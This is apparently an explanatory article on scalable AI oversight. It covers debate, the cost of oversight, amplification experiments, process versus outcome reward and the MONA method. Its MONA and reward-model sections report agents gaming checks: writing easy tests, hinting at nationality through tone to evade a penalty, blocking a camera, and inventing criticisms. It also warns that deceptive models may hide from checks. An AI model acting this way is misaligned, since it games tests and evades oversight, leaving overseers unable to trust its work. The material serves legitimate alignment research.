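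In the paper's example, Alice says that a statistical assumption in her social science research is justified. Everyone agrees to accept this if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of catching her, without knowing anything about the papers. If she had said that only 50 papers supported her, a single mistake could have overturned the conclusion. Bob could then have objected that her argument was too sensitive, and she would have lost immediately.

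To choose which part to inspect, Bob gives each part $i$ a weight $t_i\ge 0$. For every set of parts $B$ that would overturn the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them, the weights must satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in B}t_i\ge 1.$$

Bob makes the total weight as small as possible and picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight. If the smallest total is at most $\rho$, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a part that Alice is wrong about. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. Computer scientists call this total the fractional block sensitivity, and Alice loses automatically if it is above a limit fixed in advance.

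The debate continues until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. Suppose there are three levels, with 99 parts at each split and a limit of 4. Bob has at least a one-in-64 chance of catching a false answer in one debate, so about 190 debates would catch it with 95 per cent probability. Checking the whole tree would mean judging 970,299 claims. An honest Alice has to answer 297 subquestions in each debate, so she must be able to solve them all.

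In the new version, Alice and Bob each do best on every question by following the honest strategy, whatever the other does. In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so Li and colleagues think the new version should be easier to train.

They also prove that no checker can do much better if it can only ask people questions and see their answers. For a tree with $d$ levels and sensitivity $\rho$ at each split, any such checker needs on the order of $\rho^d$ questions. A protocol that examined how people reach their answers might need fewer, but this would be like reading the program that produces human judgement, which the researchers consider implausible.

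This limit is severe for arguments that need every step to be true. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 such steps, its sensitivity is 1,000, and checking one step at random finds a single error only once in 1,000 tries on average. Mathematical proofs have this form, but a computer can check them if they are written in a formal language. A business plan in which any of 1,000 decisions could ruin the company is harder to supervise this way. Alice might be able to add backup measures so that fewer decisions are critical, but a directly trained system only has to produce a plan that works.

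Some developers may not need a second model to get these guarantees. Li and colleagues describe work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) in which one model proves its answer to a checker instead of debating another model. This works if a few wrong human judgements can't change the result, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that, in its mathematical model, any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a check on a single model with the same guarantees.

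Developers have also used a method similar to debate to train models in mathematical reasoning at large scale. Li and colleagues cite DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Mathematics suits this method because a critic who finds an error can point to the exact step, and mathematicians will usually agree that it is wrong.

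## What oversight adds to the cost and time of training

Splitting hard work into parts that people can judge helps only if the developer can afford the judging. People are slow and expensive, an amplified overseer has to run a model several times, and the developer may have to retrain a model from the start if it fails a safety check. The added cost and time depend mostly on how often the overseer has to check the model's work.

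### How often the overseer looks

An episode is one attempt at a task. If an overseer judges a fraction $p$ of the episodes, and each judgement costs $k$ times as much as an episode, judging adds $p\times k$ times the cost of running all the episodes to the cost of training.

| Cost of one judgement | Judges 1 episode in 10,000 | Judges 1 in 100 | Judges every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 episodes | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |
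| 10 episodes | 0.1% | 10% | 1,000% |
| 1,000 episodes | 10% | 1,000% | 100,000% |

The first row could be a small model marking an answer, the second a person working with several copies of a model, and the third a panel of specialists. Christiano's rule is that an overseer ten times as expensive as the AI it trains has to judge less than a tenth of what the AI does. Judging a full tenth would cost as much as the rest of training. This overseer could judge only about one episode in 100 if the gap is to stay near the 10 per cent that he thought society could handle.

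The value of $k$ depends on the work. If a chatbot's reply costs half a cent to produce and a person's judgement costs $2, $k$ is 400. If a coding agent costs $20 to run on one task and a programmer charges $20 to review the result, $k$ is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their debate research on the idea that verifying a solution is easier than finding one, which suggests that $k$ could fall as tasks get longer. But it may not fall if the overseer has to check the agent's reasons as well as its results.

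Judging fewer episodes saves money but weakens the training. This is a problem for the random audits that *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes. Suppose an audit costs as much as 1,000 episodes, so the developer audits one episode in 10,000 to keep the added cost to 10 per cent. If the model deceives people in 1 per cent of episodes, audits will catch it about once in a million episodes. Taxpayers can read about the penalty for fraud before they file, but a model mostly learns from penalties it has received, so one penalty in a million episodes may teach it very little.

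An overseer that needs a lot of computing could also make the finished system less capable. In a discussion with Christiano, a commenter pointed out that an agent with a simple reward can learn to predict it accurately, then use that prediction to test many possible actions. If the reward comes from an overseer that uses ten times as much computing as the agent, the agent has to rely on a rough imitation of the overseer, and each test takes more of the agent's computing. The agent would therefore test fewer actions and perform worse, even if training was cheap.

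Most schemes need several kinds of oversight at once. Suppose a developer trains on a million episodes that cost $1 each.

| What the developer adds | How much | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | People judge 1 episode in 100, at $5 each | $50,000 |
| Calls to an amplified overseer | It judges another 1 in 100, at $10 each | $100,000 |
| Votes of three | Two more copies of the overseer repeat each of its judgements | $200,000 |
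| Adversarial training | Before 1 episode in 200, a model spends $20 searching for a situation that makes the system misbehave | $100,000 |
| A check on the finished model | Half of the models fail, and the developer starts again each time | $1,450,000 on average |

The first four items raise the cost by 45 per cent, but the final check doubles the whole bill, including those four items. If a model passes the check with probability $q$, and each new attempt has the same chance, overseen training costs

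$$\frac{1+\sum_i p_i k_i}{q}$$

times as much as direct training, on average. A developer can shrink the top of this fraction by judging less often, but a low $q$ is much harder to make up for.

### Votes of three

Repeating votes at every level of a tree of subquestions adds a lot of work. Suppose each person splits a question into two, and there are five rounds of splitting. Without votes, there are 32 questions at the bottom of the tree. If three people separately attempt every question that needs splitting, there are 7,776, or 243 times as many.

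Distillation avoids most of this cost because the current model has already learned to answer the subquestions. To produce one training answer, three people each ask the model two subquestions, so the model runs six times instead of two. The developer pays three times as much for each round's answers, but this increase doesn't compound from one round to the next.

In return, the developer can get much more reliable answers. In the earlier example of an answer that depends on 20 subanswers, having three copies vote on each subanswer raises the chance that all 20 are right from 82 per cent to more than 99 per cent, if the copies make mistakes independently. If all the copies share half of their mistakes, the chance rises only to about 90 per cent.

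Many questions also have more than one good answer, so copies can't just count matching replies. Christiano proposes that three agents discuss the question, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of. This helps only if agents can recognise good suggestions that they didn't make. For example, if agents pick at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and can't tell which is bad, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1 per cent. Long plans are even harder, because the other two agents have to understand a plan well enough to continue it if the agent that proposed it fails.

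Voting makes agents more reliable but somewhat less able, because agents that spend time arguing have less time to think. Suppose amplification adds five points of ability but makes errors ten times as common, while voting subtracts two points and makes errors 100 times rarer. Two rounds of amplification and one round of voting would then add eight points and leave errors as common as before. If voting subtracted 12 points instead, the system would end up two points weaker than it started.

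Developers may need fewer votes if they train a model to maximise an overseer's approval instead of imitating the overseer. If the overseer gives the wrong rating 1 per cent of the time, and ratings run from 0 to 1, the average reward for an action changes by at most 0.01. A model that maximises this reward should still avoid very bad actions, whereas a perfect imitator would copy the overseer's mistakes.

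### Checks that a model can fail

Hubinger points out that amplification could be uncompetitive if its models rarely pass their safety checks. This could happen if training doesn't naturally produce models transparent enough for an overseer to inspect. Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, says such a check gives developers a "mulligan", golf's term for a second try after a bad shot. Retraining a large model could cost as much as training it the first time.

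Checking a model during training reduces how much training must be repeated after a failure. If half of all training runs go wrong and the developer finds out only at the end, the developer needs two full runs on average. If an overseer instead checks the model after each tenth of the run, catches any problem in the tenth where it began, and has the developer repeat only that tenth, the expected extra training falls from 100 per cent to about 7 per cent. This assumes that repeating the tenth gives the model a fresh chance to pass. In Hubinger's version, the amplified overseer inspects the model at intervals, but he warns that once a model becomes deceptive, it might hide this from later checks.

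Repeating the training doesn't help if every run fails for the same reason. The developer then has to find a new method, which could take years of research. Each new attempt is also another chance for an unsafe model to pass the safety check. Suppose only one model in ten is safe, and the check passes every safe model and 5 per cent of unsafe ones. If the developer keeps training until a model passes, the released model has a 31 per cent chance of being unsafe.

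Developers could also use what Hubinger calls relaxed adversarial training, in which they train the model to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This could make the model much more likely to pass, but the overseer may have to do far more work. Suppose an inspection costs as much as 1,000 episodes, and training takes a million episodes. A hundred occasional inspections add 10 per cent to the cost of training, while the 10,000 that relaxed adversarial training might require add 1,000 per cent. If only one model in 20 passes with occasional inspections, the developer pays on average 22 times the cost of direct training to get a model that passes. Relaxed adversarial training would be cheaper, at about 14 times, if it raised the pass rate to 80 per cent. But if half of the models already passed with occasional inspections, it would cost more than it saved.

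A model trained this way might also learn to look safe to the overseer without being safe, especially if developers train it for approval as well. Training for approval does have a practical advantage, because the overseer can give a single rating for both usefulness and safety.

### Amplification against correct answers

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) compared amplification directly with training on correct answers. It used five problems that a computer can solve exactly, so it could measure how much amplification slowed the model's learning.

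| Task | What the model had to work out | Questions to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after dozens of repeats of one shuffle of 64 items | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions, many of which refer to other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point, among 64 points | 20,000 |
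| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0??1?? | 10,000 |

In the shuffling task, the overseer could look up where one shuffle sends an item. To find where an item goes after 12 shuffles, the overseer asked the model where the item goes after six, then where an item in that new position goes after six more. The model's replies were useless at first, so it could learn to answer only the questions that the overseer could answer alone. Once the model could answer those, the overseer could use its replies to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learned to answer those too.

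Christiano and colleagues recorded the overseer's decisions and trained a second model to imitate them, so the overseer didn't have to answer every training question. The imitator worked with the main model to produce most of the training answers. It only had to learn how to split questions and combine replies, which is much easier than solving the whole task. The imitator kept learning throughout training because the main model's replies changed as that model improved.

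Amplification greatly reduced the work people would have to do. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while with amplification the overseer answered at most 24,000 questions. At $1 per answer, 24,000 answers would cost $24,000, compared with $20 million for 20 million correct answers.

It did not save computation, however. The model learned all five tasks with what Christiano and colleagues call "at worst a modest slowdown" in training steps, but each question took about twice as much computation. Both models ran three to ten times to produce one answer. This took about as long as training the main model on that answer about ten times, after which the researchers discarded it.

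Producing an answer took roughly ten times as much computation as training on it once, and the researchers produced one new answer for every ten uses. In the cost model, $k$ was therefore about 10, $p$ was about 1/10, and the overhead was about 100 per cent. If the model had used each answer only once, training would have taken about 11 times as much computation as training on correct answers that took none to produce. The extra computation didn't delay the experiment, because a separate machine produced the answers while the model trained.

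This is encouraging because correct answers are a very demanding standard. Amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has correct answers, so a rival who trained a model directly would also have to use something worse. The experiment also shows that a model can learn from its own improving answers without outside results to correct them, at least when the method of splitting questions is sound.

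But the overseer in these experiments was a short program that always split questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate people doing so. They expected realistic tasks to need many more human answers, partly because imitating a person might require a high-quality language model. Developers now have such models, so this obstacle is smaller than it was in 2018.

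The experiment also started with a set of questions that already covered the subquestions the overseer would ask. For a question like whether a city should buy electric buses, somebody would first have to work out which subquestions to train on, and the model would have to use some of its capacity to answer them. Errors could also matter more. At each level of difficulty, the model was less accurate than the amplified system it learned from, and that system was slightly less accurate than the model was one level down. These losses were small over a few levels, but the experiment doesn't show how large they would be over 20.

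### Getting more from each human judgement

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and others, calls using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive". They instead trained a reward model to predict people's judgements, and needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

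The agent may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent kept moving towards a key without picking it up, because the reward model scored the approach highly.

Developers have to keep collecting labels as the agent changes, which can take time as well as money. If they pause training 20 times and wait three days for new labels each time, they add 60 days. If they keep training while people label, they add almost no time, but the agent has longer to exploit an outdated reward model. Christiano notes that ratings of one system's answers are less reusable than a database of correct answers, since a new system will give different answers. He suggests asking people which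 of two answers is better instead of having them give scores, because their standards for a good score rise as systems improve.

Developers can also choose which episodes people review. Suppose a reward model is unsure about 1,000 of 100,000 episodes. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten of these, so asking people about the uncertain ones should improve the reward model much more. The risk is that nobody checks episodes where the reward model is confident but wrong. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

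Less detailed labels are cheaper. A person can watch a video of a robot and record whether it succeeded, or can label every frame, which takes up to 300 times as many labels for a 300-frame video. But a single label gives much less information about which movements were good, so training may need more videos or a way to learn from unlabelled ones.

### Feedback written by models

A model can also replace the people who give the labels. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a short list of principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. They then have a model use the principles to choose the better of two answers, and train a reward model on these choices. Anthropic replaced human labels about harmfulness this way, but still used people's choices about helpfulness.

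If a person charges $1 for a comparison and a model can make one for a cent, a million comparisons cost $1 million from people and $10,000 from the model. In 2023, researchers at Google found that feedback from a model could work about as well as feedback from people for training a model to summarise text. Readers preferred summaries from models trained with either kind of feedback to those from a model trained with neither about 70 per cent of the time, and liked the two kinds about equally. But people can easily judge a summary, and models are trained on many human opinions about good writing. The result doesn't show that a model would give good feedback on work that people can't judge, where overseers most need help. If the judging model misses the same errors as the model it trains, more feedback won't correct them.

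Developers can keep some human expertise by having specialists write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. A model then grades each attempt against the rubric. If a specialist charges $150 for a rubric and the model uses it on 1,000 attempts, the specialist's work costs 15 cents per attempt. But the AI being trained learns to satisfy the rubric, so its answers may get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

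Debate also relies on models to replace human judges, because training takes so many games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself without needing a human judge. Judging that many debates at ten minutes each would take about 400 years of full-time work. If people judged only 20,000 debates and developers trained a model to predict their decisions on the rest, the human judging would take less than two years. Hubinger suggests training such a predictor but warns that it could create its own safety and competitiveness problems.

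Even with an automatic judge, if two debaters make eight statements between them, each as long as an ordinary answer, producing the debate takes roughly eight times as much computing as producing the answer. Both debaters can learn from the result, which offsets some of the extra computing.

### What a rival has to pay too

When no program can check the work, a developer who skips oversight still has to pay for graders to provide a training signal. If graders would add 20 per cent to the cost of training and overseers would add 50 per cent, training with oversight would cost 25 per cent more than training without it. Some checking may also recover its cost by improving the model, as when DeepSeekMath-V2's proof critics help to improve its mathematics.

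The total cost also depends on which stages of training need oversight. Post-training took about a sixth of Olmo 3's training time. If amplification doubled the computation for that stage alone, it would add 16 per cent to the total cost. The increase would be larger for a company that does more reinforcement learning. Christiano, however, wants to train the question-answerer alongside the main model from the beginning, which would double the total cost if it doubled the computation throughout.

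## Whether rewarding approved steps works as well as rewarding results

Outcome reward depends only on a model's final result, such as whether a program passes its tests, while process reward depends on an overseer's judgement of the individual steps. A model trained with outcome reward can discover methods that no overseer would have thought of, but it can also learn to exploit faults in the test. Process reward restricts the model to methods that the overseer understands and approves of, which may limit how good it can get.

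### How each reward assigns credit

Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens, gives away 6 pens and sells the rest for 2 dollars each. A model makes four attempts to work out how much money the shop takes in. The correct answer is 180 dollars. Under the process reward, a step scores 1 only if the overseer thinks everything up to that point is correct.

| Attempt | Working | Outcome reward | Process reward, step by step |
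|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 90; 90 × 2 = 180 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 6 = 80; 80 × 2 = 160 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| C | 12 × 8 = 98; 98 − 6 = 90; 90 × 2 = 180 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| D | 12 × 16 = 192; 6 × 2 = 12; 192 − 12 = 180 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, if the overseer can't see where the 16 came from |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* writes the process reward as a sum, $\sum_t r_t(x,z_{1:t})$, where the score for each step $t$ depends on the problem $x$ and the reasoning so far, $z_{1:t}$. The outcome reward is a single number for the whole attempt, so the training method has to spread it over the steps.

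DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did this for its reasoning model R1 by comparing attempts at the same problem. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, attempt $i$ gets the value

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes the whole attempt more likely if this is positive and less likely if it is negative. With the outcome rewards in the table, A, C and D each get about 0.58 and B gets −1.73. Training therefore discourages B's correct multiplication as strongly as its mistake in subtraction, and encourages C's two mistakes, which happen to cancel out.

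Over thousands of attempts, most of this evens out, because correct multiplications lead to correct answers more often than wrong ones do. It evens out much more slowly on long problems. If a solution has 30 steps and the model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, only about 4 per cent of its attempts will be right. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. At that success rate, all 16 would fail about half the time. They would then all get the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from the question. Process reward would still give the model credit for the steps before the first mistake.

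Attempt D uses a sound method, since a box of pens sells for 16 dollars, but process reward teaches the model to avoid that method if the overseer doesn't understand it.

### Two experiments on mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of reward on school word problems like the one about pens. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model in several ways and measured how often its final answer was wrong. They also measured what they called trace error, which is how often people found a wrong step in a solution whose final answer was right.

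| What the model learned from | Wrong final answers | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, then reward for right final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Five worked examples, then reward from a model trained to predict right answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Thousands of human solutions, then reward for right final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Thousands of human solutions, then reward for correct steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

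Each model made 96 attempts at each problem, and a reward model helped choose the best one. On 1,000 problems, the first model would get 834 answers right and the last would get 871, or 37 more. But about 103 of the first model's right answers would rest on faulty reasoning, compared with 33 of the last model's. If only right answers with sound reasoning count, the last model would get about 107 more than the first.

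The third row complicates this, because outcome reward did no visible harm to a model that had already learned from human solutions. The second row is more surprising. Its reward model was trained only on whether solutions reached the right answer, yet its scores agreed better with people's judgements of the steps than with the final answers. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their data, and a wrong step in a short arithmetic problem usually does lead to a wrong answer. The trace error rates are also imprecise. Raters checked 200 problems per model, and the 12.4 per cent figure would be 2.1 if both raters had to see the mistake and 22.8 if only one did.

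*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison at OpenAI, with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 98 per cent each scores 82 per cent, but if one of those steps drops to 30 per cent, the score falls to 25 per cent.

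They then used this reward model to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. It picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it picked a correct one 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

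The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They had their large process reward model, instead of people, label the same solutions either step by step or as a whole, then trained small reward models on those labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. They did better even when the whole-solution labels marked right answers reached through faulty reasoning as incorrect, so the advantage came partly from showing where a solution went wrong.

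Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has "a negative alignment tax", because the method that was easier to oversee also performed better. They thought the earlier DeepMind result was consistent with theirs, because a little process supervision and a lot of outcome supervision perform about equally well.

This is the most encouraging result for overseen training in this area, but it comes from using reward models to choose between finished solutions. The researchers deliberately didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. That would be a much harder test, because a model in training can adapt to its reward model's mistakes over thousands of updates. The problems also came from school competitions, where people can check every step, and the researchers didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

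### Why DeepSeek chose results

DeepSeek did the training that the OpenAI researchers had left out, using outcome reward. It trained R1-Zero, the first version of its model, from a base model and rewarded it for right answers and for laying out its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek put no other limits on the reasoning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would hold the model back. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The model also learned to write longer solutions, check its own work and try other approaches, although it got no reward for those steps.

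*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among the developers' unsuccessful attempts. In general reasoning, it was hard to define a step. It was also hard to judge whether a step was correct, because models might not label steps well enough and people couldn't label enough of them. A model trained against a process reward model also learned to exploit it, so the developers would have had to keep retraining the reward model, which takes computing and complicates the work. They did find process reward models good at ranking finished answers. Lightman and colleagues had tested that use, so the two results don't contradict each other.

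R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded the next version, R1, for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning more readable, but DeepSeek measured a slight drop in performance. The developers also first trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, a little more than R1-Zero, but 78.8 per cent on a Chinese competition where R1-Zero had scored 88.1. R1 went through several other stages of training, so readability may not explain either difference.

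R1's developers used outcome rewards only for work that a program could check. For writing and general conversation, they used reward models trained on preferences. They limited these to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage because they found that more steps could lead R1 to exploit the reward models. They describe reinforcement learning on complex tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge.

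### Step scores without an overseer

Much of the research since then gets step scores without asking anyone to judge the steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes several methods that score a step by how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose a model has written five steps of a solution, and seven of ten attempts to finish it from there get the right answer. After the sixth step, only three of ten do, so the sixth step gets a score of −0.4.

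This helps with the credit problem, but it gives the developer no oversight. If a step makes the test easier to cheat, more of the later attempts will pass, and the step will score well. Researchers call these scores process rewards, but the methods are closer to direct training than to overseen training.

The 2026 comparisons that do reward the reasoning itself have mixed results. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied how much of the reward depended on whether a model's reasoning matched the expected steps in logic problems. Rewarding only the outcome left the model worse than before training at abductive reasoning, which means inferring an explanation from observations. Basing a fifth of the reward on the steps was enough to undo this decline. However, *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step feedback can make training unstable and reasoning needlessly long.

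Process reward models also tend to give higher scores to solutions that read well. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by subtracting the average score of the wrong attempts from each wrong attempt's score. If three wrong attempts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, they end up with 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so good style alone no longer raises the score much. Even when every attempt fails, the model can still learn which was best. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise takes it as settled that step scores are useful, and examines how to add them without losing the reliability of a checked answer.

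### Judging whole proofs

DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning when it wanted a model that could write proofs. A proof often has no final number to check, and a model can reach a right number by bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with small errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. They trained a model, called a verifier, to list the problems in a proof and then give it a score that matched the mathematicians' score.

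At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and making up the errors it listed. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the criticisms were real. By that model's assessment, the average quality of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

They then used the verifier's score as the reward for a model that writes proofs and grades its own work. The proof counts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why it fails gets 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect gets nothing. The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians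 graded these proofs.

So judgements of reasoning can train a very capable model on work where outcome reward doesn't apply. The verifier gives one score to the whole proof, though, so this isn't quite step-by-step oversight. People were also less involved as training went on. In the last two rounds, models produced all the new labels by criticising each proof many times and checking the criticisms. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

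The hardest problems also took a lot of computing. For each one, the model started with 64 proofs, analysed every proof 64 times, and then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. A rival could instead have a model write formal proofs that a program can check, as AlphaProof did, so direct training isn't ruled out even here.

### MONA

Scoring the steps doesn't by itself stop a model from planning to exploit a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all the steps, so a model can learn to do something slightly odd in step 1 because it makes cheating easier in step 2. *MONA*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, proposes a way to prevent this called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

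In situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent towards the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j),$$

which is the immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect from all later steps. The factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. MONA trains the agent to maximise

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a).$$

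$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. What actually happens later does not affect the reward for this action.

Suppose an agent has to write tests for a program and then write the program. An overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover every case, so simple tests and thorough tests both score 0.9. The program then scores 1 on the simple tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. With $\gamma=1$, ordinary reinforcement learning adds the test and program scores, which gives 1.9 for simple tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the agent learns to write simple tests. With MONA, both kinds of test still score 0.9, so the agent has no reason to make its tests easier.

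Farquhar and colleagues tried both methods in three environments. Within each main comparison, the two agents got the same rewards for the same steps.

| Environment | The task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write ten tests for a coding problem, then write the code | Learned to write simple tests that poor code could pass | Scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden, better ones |
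| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary | Decided about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality |
| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole watched by a camera, in a simple grid game | Learned to block the camera with a box and push both boxes in | Pushed in one box, as intended |

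In the loan data, an applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality always did. Another model penalised summaries that mentioned nationality, and neither agent was penalised often. But the agent with ordinary training got round the penalty by writing that a Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio and that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income.

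The system trained with MONA earned less reward in training than its rival. It was still better on the coding problems, because some of the rival's reward came from easy tests. On the loans it was less accurate, but it lost only the accuracy that depended on information the developers had told it not to use.

The researchers designed all three environments to contain a fault that an agent could exploit, so the experiments show what MONA can gain when there is such a fault, but not what it would lose on ordinary work. The language model tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model for its time. For the coding task, the researchers also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved the problems too well to have much to learn.

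Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. For example, the coding agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. An agent may also flatter or mislead the overseer to get approval, and people sometimes approve wrong answers. If a model has picked up goals of its own, it might pursue them over many steps even though its training doesn't reward this. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think developers can still catch most exploitation by monitoring.

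### Can an overseer look far enough ahead?

Christiano answered the objection about long-term work by saying that an overseer can approve of something today because it will be useful later. MONA tests this reply. In the grid game, MONA worked very well when the researchers calculated the forecasts from a policy that already behaved as they wanted. Even with very inaccurate forecasts, the agent could do well without cheating, but only if it took real rewards from several later steps into account.

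The reply is weaker when nobody has good forecasts to begin with. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated the grid experiment but replaced the perfect forecasts with an overseer that had to learn to make them. In a small pilot, the agent didn't cheat under the best learned overseer, but mostly because it didn't do much. It did what the researchers wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with perfect forecasts. According to the paper, the rate was low because the agent hadn't learned enough, and better training might fix that.

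An agent could also see further ahead than its overseer, but MONA would still train it to do whatever the overseer expects to work best, just as an agent trained on the running coach's scores learns to recommend the coach's favourite programme.

Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain its choice before the overseer makes a forecast, although this makes it easier for the agent to talk the overseer into approving something bad. An explanation doesn't help if the agent has only a sense, from thousands of earlier projects, that the overseer's choice will go wrong. In that case the overseer's foresight limits performance, and making the agent more capable doesn't help.

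Small errors can also add up. Suppose the overseer forecasts each action's total value, assuming the best possible choices afterwards, and is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. The action with the highest forecast is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, so an agent that always picks it loses at most $2\varepsilon T$ over $T$ steps. If a job is worth 100 points and every forecast is within one point, the agent loses at most 2 points on a single decision but could lose 60 over 30 decisions. The loss would usually be much smaller if the errors were random, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for familiar methods, could bring it closer to that limit.

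The clearest example of what an agent trained with MONA might miss is a move in Go. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They still expect MONA to allow performance well beyond that of people, because an overseer can recognise a good plan without being able to produce it. No experiment has yet shown how far beyond human performance MONA agents can go.

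### Better forecasts can let the cheating back in

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried the obvious way to improve a forecast, which is to see what happens. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from the agent's summary and used the result as the approval. The agent soon learned to describe applicants in a tone that pushed the frozen copy towards the right decision, so nationality affected the loans again.

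They arrange the options on a scale. At the safe end, the overseer approves of an action only if it would help the overseer finish the job personally. This is very restrictive, so they expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent does next. Further along the scale, the overseer runs simulations. At the far end, the overseer waits for the real result and rewards the agent for it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

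The overseer could also consult a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. This resembles amplification and would raise the limit on what the agent can learn. However, traders betting on the loan decisions might notice the hints about nationality and correctly predict a high reward, but have no reason to mention the hints. The overseer would then unknowingly approve of the cheating.

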